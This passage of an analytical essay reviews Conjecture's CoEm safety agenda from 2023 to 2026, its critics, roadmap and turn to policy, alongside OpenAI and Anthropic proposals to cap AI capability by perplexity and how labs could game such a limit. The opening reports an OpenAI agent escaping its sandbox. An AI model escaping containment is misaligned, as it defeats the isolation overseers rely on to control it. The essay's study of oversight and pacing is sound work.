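The critics were right about speed, but these results don't show that the faster systems are safe, and the developers of those systems are worried too. An AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and the company says it responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Conjecture's rivals have a large lead in ability, but they have not solved the safety problem that led Conjecture to choose a slower design.

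### Proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic to limit AI

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal is separate from Conjecture's agenda. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to restrict it.

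OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capabilities could rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want all laboratories to follow shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost". CoEm's critics had raised the same concern, that a developer who accepts restrictions alone may lose to competitors.

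The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit can rise and still be strict if raising it requires good evidence. But the proposal restricts nobody until somebody sets a number and enforces it.

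Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" the same day and said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Delays of days or weeks would barely help a design that may need several extra years.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure, following a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. For a text of n tokens,

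perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pachocki wanted each laboratory to promise not to go below an agreed level until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a specified milestone.

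Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

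*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clear example of the first problem: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect that loss. Lorica also raises another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

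Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how a company could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. The company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains that letter, and the model's loss on each of those tokens is 20 higher than it would otherwise be. Its average loss would rise by 0.02, enough to hide almost a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development, and could be part of a larger set of rules.

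A perplexity limit would also miss much of what Conjecture wanted to control. It applies to the base model, so a company could run 10,000 copies, connect them to the internet and give them a goal without changing the perplexity score. A CoEm and an autonomous agent built on the same base model would count as equally capable. The first threshold OpenAI described would suit CoEm better because it depends on whether people can monitor what a model does, and a developer with readable software would have less to prove.

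## What was published, and how the programme changed from 2023 to 2026

Conjecture appears never to have released a CoEm that outsiders could test in this way. It presented CoEm first as its main safety proposal, then as a product for businesses, and finally as the last phase of a longer software plan. In March 2026, Leahy published a retrospective announcing that Conjecture was winding down.

### The proposal and its unanswered questions

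In February 2023 Conjecture introduced CoEm as its "new primary safety proposal and research direction", but did not publish the technical details. Two weeks later, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees posted questions about the company's methods, staffing and strategy. They accepted that some answers might reveal infohazards, but hoped the company could give others safely.

Conjecture promised a follow-up post and seems never to have published it. Its later documents answer some of the questions in passing.

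| Question in 2023 | Closest thing to an answer |
|---|---|
| What are the building blocks? | Small programs that mix ordinary code with calls to a language model (December 2024) |
| What would an experiment look like? | An outline of deliberate teaching, without results (December 2024) |
| How will developers use less Magic? | A rule to prefer readable code, but no way to measure Magic |
| How can developers forecast what an understood system will be able to do later? | None |
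| Does the plan need governments to stop companies from relying on Magic? | In effect yes, since the 2024 roadmap assumes that nobody goes straight for superintelligence |
| How many technical researchers does Conjecture have, and what share of its alignment work will go into CoEm? | None |

The answer about governments came 21 months late. Readers in 2023 were arguing about whether CoEm could keep up with ordinary AI, and they would have judged the proposal differently if Conjecture had told them CoEm wasn't meant to win an open race.

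### An anonymous critique and a defence

In June 2023 an anonymous group published a long post about Conjecture, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the second in a series. The company had raised about $10 million and had at least 22 employees. The critics estimated that about a third of them worked on products. They thought the company's first product, a speech transcription tool called Verbalize, was easy to use but no more powerful than existing open-source software.

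They called most of the company's public research low quality. They said it consisted largely of isolated observations that nobody had tested in other settings, with unclear assumptions and evidence that looked cherry-picked. They thought all of Conjecture's research together would fall short of a research workshop paper, which they considered a modest standard. They blamed this partly on inexperience, which they said the company readily acknowledged. Leahy had an undergraduate degree and two years of professional work in machine learning, while Alfour's main experience was running a cryptocurrency software firm.

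The critics had less information when they assessed CoEm. They considered it extremely challenging and doubted that it was feasible. They argued that because it would take so much effort and talent, readers needed to know how Conjecture planned to carry it out, but Conjecture was withholding those plans. They suggested that Conjecture share the details with a few trusted researchers.

They also saw no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. This matters for CoEm because investors may lose patience with a readable system if an unreadable one sells better. One remedy they proposed was to transfer voting control to an independent board once the company's value passed a set threshold.

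According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture described itself to investors as more focused on products than it did to people in AI safety. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff had heard that the investors understood what they were investing in. Both accounts rest on private conversations, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

Conjecture saw a draft before publication, and the critics printed its reply with the post. The company objected that the post read like a hit piece, and some commenters agreed.

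The commenter who disputed the claim about investors also gave the fullest defence of Conjecture. They had no stake in the company and had their own doubts about CoEm, but argued that the critics were judging high-risk research by the wrong standard. Conjecture was trying one long shot after another, often for only about two weeks, and publishing preliminary reports. Most long shots fail, so the commenter wanted people to judge how the company chose and ran its projects.

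This point about early results is reasonable, because a good laboratory that tries ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing at all of them. The critics replied that funders have to judge a laboratory by something, and that $10 million and 20 staff was a lot to support on speculation alone. They also wanted the cost of the failures to count. A friend of Leahy's, who didn't find the attacks on his character convincing, agreed that people should expect more rigour from Conjecture. The friend pointed out that the core of its simulator theory predated the company, and that another year of work had not made the theory technically solid.

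The sparse coding work that the commenter mentioned was an early success for Conjecture. It persuaded some independent researchers to change direction, and sparse autoencoders later became a standard tool. But this work was part of the interpretability programme that Conjecture gave up for CoEm. Many interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, lead author on Conjecture's sparse autoencoder post. The defence is therefore fairly convincing for the company's early research, but gives little support to the agenda that replaced it.

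### CoEm as a product for businesses

Clearer Thinking introduced Conjecture in June 2023 as a company "focused on making AI systems boundable and corrigible". A month later, Conjecture advertised CoEm as "AI designed to emulate trusted, human reasoning" and said it would "slot into personal and business workflows with ease". Users would be able to read how the system solved a problem, edit the method and correct its errors. For example, a recruiter might open the workflow for screening applications and delete a rule that rejects anyone with a gap in employment.

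The page contrasts two ways of building AI. On the "risky 'default' path", a company trains a superintelligent model, tunes it to be as general and powerful as possible, adds agents, and gives the system open access to tools and an unbounded environment. On Conjecture's path, developers train models for specific, predictable tasks, combine them with other components, and use the result to automate real workflows. They then "bootstrap to solve harder and more complex workflows". This last step makes the system more capable, and the chart doesn't indicate where developers should stop.

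The language also became more confident. In June Leahy had called a CoEm hypothetical, but the July page says in the present tense that CoEm systems "show you how they work". It also promises "guarantees about what the system will do" once a system is in use, which is stronger than the February goal of making systems boundable. Conjecture published nothing between February and July to support this promise.

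The company also wrote that, to its knowledge, CoEm was the only AI architecture that limits a system's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand. This is too strong as written, because MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, had both properties, though it dealt only with certain infections. It recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred written rules, and could show a doctor which rule had led to a question or conclusion. Conjecture's claim is more plausible if it refers only to general-purpose systems, but Conjecture hadn't shown that it could build one.

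Selling CoEm to businesses gave Conjecture a way to fund its research and test its tools on real work. But businesses mainly need workflows that rarely fail, while the safety case depends on limits that hold as the system gets stronger. If a program processes invoices flawlessly for a year, that is good evidence that it is reliable, but almost no evidence about whether a CoEm that does scientific research would stay within bounds.

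### The last of five phases

In the December 2024 roadmap, CoEm went from being the name for the whole programme to being its last part, after the platform, the language and the two kinds of scaling. Leahy and Alfour called the plan a sketch that would change. They reported having already done "a fair amount of work" on CoEm, but wrote that what human cognition is and how to achieve it "will have to wait for another day". Almost two years after proposing CoEm, Conjecture had still not published an account of the human cognition it wanted to emulate.

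The roadmap does name one milestone for this phase. Mathematicians learn many proof techniques from one another by word of mouth, and Leahy and Alfour wanted to distil such intuitions until software could reuse them at scale. One of their examples is the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, a technique for proving that a logical language cannot express something. It works like this:

1. The mathematician chooses two structures, such as a row of seven stones and a row of eight.
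2. One player picks a stone from either row.
3. The other player answers with a stone from the other row.
4. After n rounds, the second player wins if the chosen stones stand in the same order in both rows.

If the second player can always win, no sentence with up to n nested uses of "for every" and "there is" can tell the rows apart. The second player can always win on rows of 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ stones by copying short gaps exactly and treating all sufficiently long gaps as alike. Only one of these rows has an even number of stones. This works for every n, so no sentence in this logic can express that a row has an even number of stones.

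A programmer could write the rules of the game in a few lines. The difficult parts are recognising that the game suits a problem, choosing two structures and finding a winning strategy. Those are the intuitions Leahy and Alfour wanted to capture. The milestone is good because researchers could test it by giving a language model a set of problems with and without the distilled technique. Conjecture presented no such test. AI agents have since proved much harder theorems without anyone first writing the techniques down for them, although a readable library of techniques could still help people learn.

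Leahy and Alfour also hoped that the builders would learn from making a CoEm. They compared this to the way a good teacher comes to understand a subject better by explaining it to many different students.

The reasons for the programme had broadened too. The February 2023 proposal was about surviving the arrival of AGI. The roadmap still warns of extinction, but much of its argument is about present harms, such as low-quality AI content and software so complex that nobody is responsible for it. In one example, someone at Facebook adds a line of code that makes posts by members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If a neural network learns to do the same, the company can blame "The Algorithm".

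This is a good argument for readable software, and it doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. CoEm also has to achieve less for the argument to hold, because a readable program can help a court assign blame even if its abilities have no upper limit.

Leahy's description of the goal also changed. In 2023 Conjecture called its approach a slower path to AGI. Leahy later wrote, in reply to a reader of the roadmap, that CoEm was "not even an agenda for building AGI/ASI", and that its purpose was to keep people below that level. The later description fits the idea of a bounded system better.

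### The turn to policy

Leahy's political work began long before he left the company. A month after the CoEm proposal, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In November 2023 he spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, and he worked with ControlAI to call for a pause on AGI development.

A former intern wrote an account of Conjecture's strategy in the summer of 2023 and published an edited version about six months later, after people at the company had commented on a draft. The account presents Conjecture's technical and political programmes as parts of a single plan. According to the intern, Conjecture wanted to change how people talked about AGI, so that building ever larger black boxes would no longer seem normal. The company would first make people aware of an alternative, then make the leading companies look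 reckless enough for governments to regulate them. CoEm, or another design with safety built in, would become the usual way to build advanced AI only in the long term.

On this reading, CoEm was useful even before it worked, because it gave Conjecture an alternative to point to. The intern described it as a safety proposal for a world with looser constraints, which public argument and regulation would first have to bring about. This was the intern's best guess at the company's reasoning, and the intern didn't claim that most employees shared it. But the reading explains why Conjecture put so much effort into interviews and government while publishing little about its method.

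Shortly before the roadmap, Leahy, Alfour and three others published *The Compendium*, which collects their arguments about the race to AGI. The others included Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's Refine incubator. ControlAI's *About Us* page later listed Shimi as a policy researcher, so Leahy was not the only one to move in this direction.

Conjecture published two tutorials for its platform on 5 and 13 December 2024. In April 2025, these and the roadmap were still the latest articles on its website. The company had announced the roadmap as a plan for "2025 and beyond", but its articles page showed no progress report by then.

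In the March 2026 retrospective, Leahy also announced that he was becoming US Director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. Although Conjecture has ended, someone may still be maintaining Tactics or CTAC, and former staff may be continuing the research elsewhere.

ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. It has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected representatives. It wants a worldwide ban that applies to everyone, including companies and foreign states. It doesn't support a moratorium on AI data centres because it thinks this would leave the extinction risk in place. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first bill in Congress to propose banning the development of superintelligence. The bill has not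 become law.

Leahy's move is consistent with his view that governance was mandatory. But even under a ban, someone would have to build the bounded systems. ControlAI's description of its work in the United States lists briefings, campaigns and legislation, but no plan to develop CoEms.

### What Conjecture published

The table below lists the main public output of the CoEm programme and grades it as evidence that the approach works.

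| Output | Date | What it provides | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | February 2023 | Aims and the properties of a finished CoEm | None; it is an argument |
| Two long interviews with Leahy | April and June 2023 | The fullest account of the causal trace | None; he describes a hypothetical system |
| Introduction | July 2023 | Design rules and promises to users | None |
| Roadmap | December 2024 | A plan in five phases and reports of internal progress | Weak, because the reports come without data |
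| Tactics | December 2024 | A platform that people could use | Good evidence that small programs of this kind run |
| CTAC | December 2024 | An early language that people could try | Some evidence that the language is usable |
| Tutorials for two games | December 2024 | Examples of programs on the platform | Weak; the programs are tiny |

Conjecture appears to have published no benchmark, research paper on CoEm or complete CoEm. People who tried its software could see that a readable program can call a language model at chosen points. But many other tools could do that by 2024, so the software does little to test the more ambitious claims about bounded science and predictable abilities.

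Games are also a poor test of reliability. In Endless Alchemy, earth and wind make "dust", but "sand" would have been just as good. Nobody loses money over the answer, and no player needs to know why the model chose it. The earlier railway refund example would have been a better demonstration, because the correct amount is known.

Conjecture could have run an inexpensive benchmark by giving the same language model 200 refund claims twice, once as a single request and once through a tactic with a readable trace. It could then have compared the errors, the cost, and how often clerks caught wrong answers. The result would have supported the agenda if clerks had caught many more of the tactic's mistakes, even if the tactic had been slower and no more accurate.

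### How much secrecy explains

The June 2023 critics considered Conjecture's secrecy policy fairly standard, and compared it to the way hedge funds and classified projects keep teams apart. Conjecture had published the policy hoping others would copy it. It reported that many were "verbally supportive", but that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar.

Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator", with "access to all secrets and private projects". *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argues that this made him the only person who could see everything the company was doing. Other employees might not know a project existed, so they were in a poor position to question the overall strategy. The critics weren't sure how serious this was in practice. Such secrecy is a particular problem for research on readable systems, where the main test is whether people other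 than the designer can follow the reasoning.

Secrecy does explain why the proposal contained so little about method. If Conjecture had found a better way to build capable systems, publishing it could have helped the companies it wanted to slow down. It also weakens any conclusion from the lack of results. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Conjecture had a working method and that it didn't. Let q be the probability that a company with a working method would publish good evidence of it, and assume that a company without one can't. If no such evidence appears, the probability that the method exists becomes

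(1 − q) / (2 − q)

This is about 9% for an open laboratory with q = 0.9 and about 44% for a secretive company with q = 0.2. Silence from a secretive company is therefore only weak evidence of failure, because it lowers the probability of success only slightly from the initial 50%.

The end of the company is further evidence that Conjecture didn't have a working method, because a for-profit company with one would have had something valuable to sell. This evidence isn't conclusive, since companies can run out of money before a sound idea pays off, and Leahy had already said he couldn't afford the computing power and staff for pretraining research.

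Secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps. Conjecture could have told readers how many people worked on CoEm, or that the plan depended on government restrictions, without helping a competitor build anything. It could also have shown results without explaining the method. For example, outside testers could have changed one step in a system's trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. Conjecture could also have published a list of tasks it predicted the next version would fail at, then let people try them when that version was ready.

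Outsiders still can't check the progress that Leahy and Alfour reported in 2024, so they can't tell whether a method worked or looked promising and later failed.

The critics had asked for rigorous negative results because such results can save other researchers from dead ends. When research is secret, others can't learn from its failures or its successes. If Conjecture's internal research stays private now that the project has ended, another group that wants to build a CoEm will have to start from the published documents and may repeat mistakes Conjecture's staff already made.
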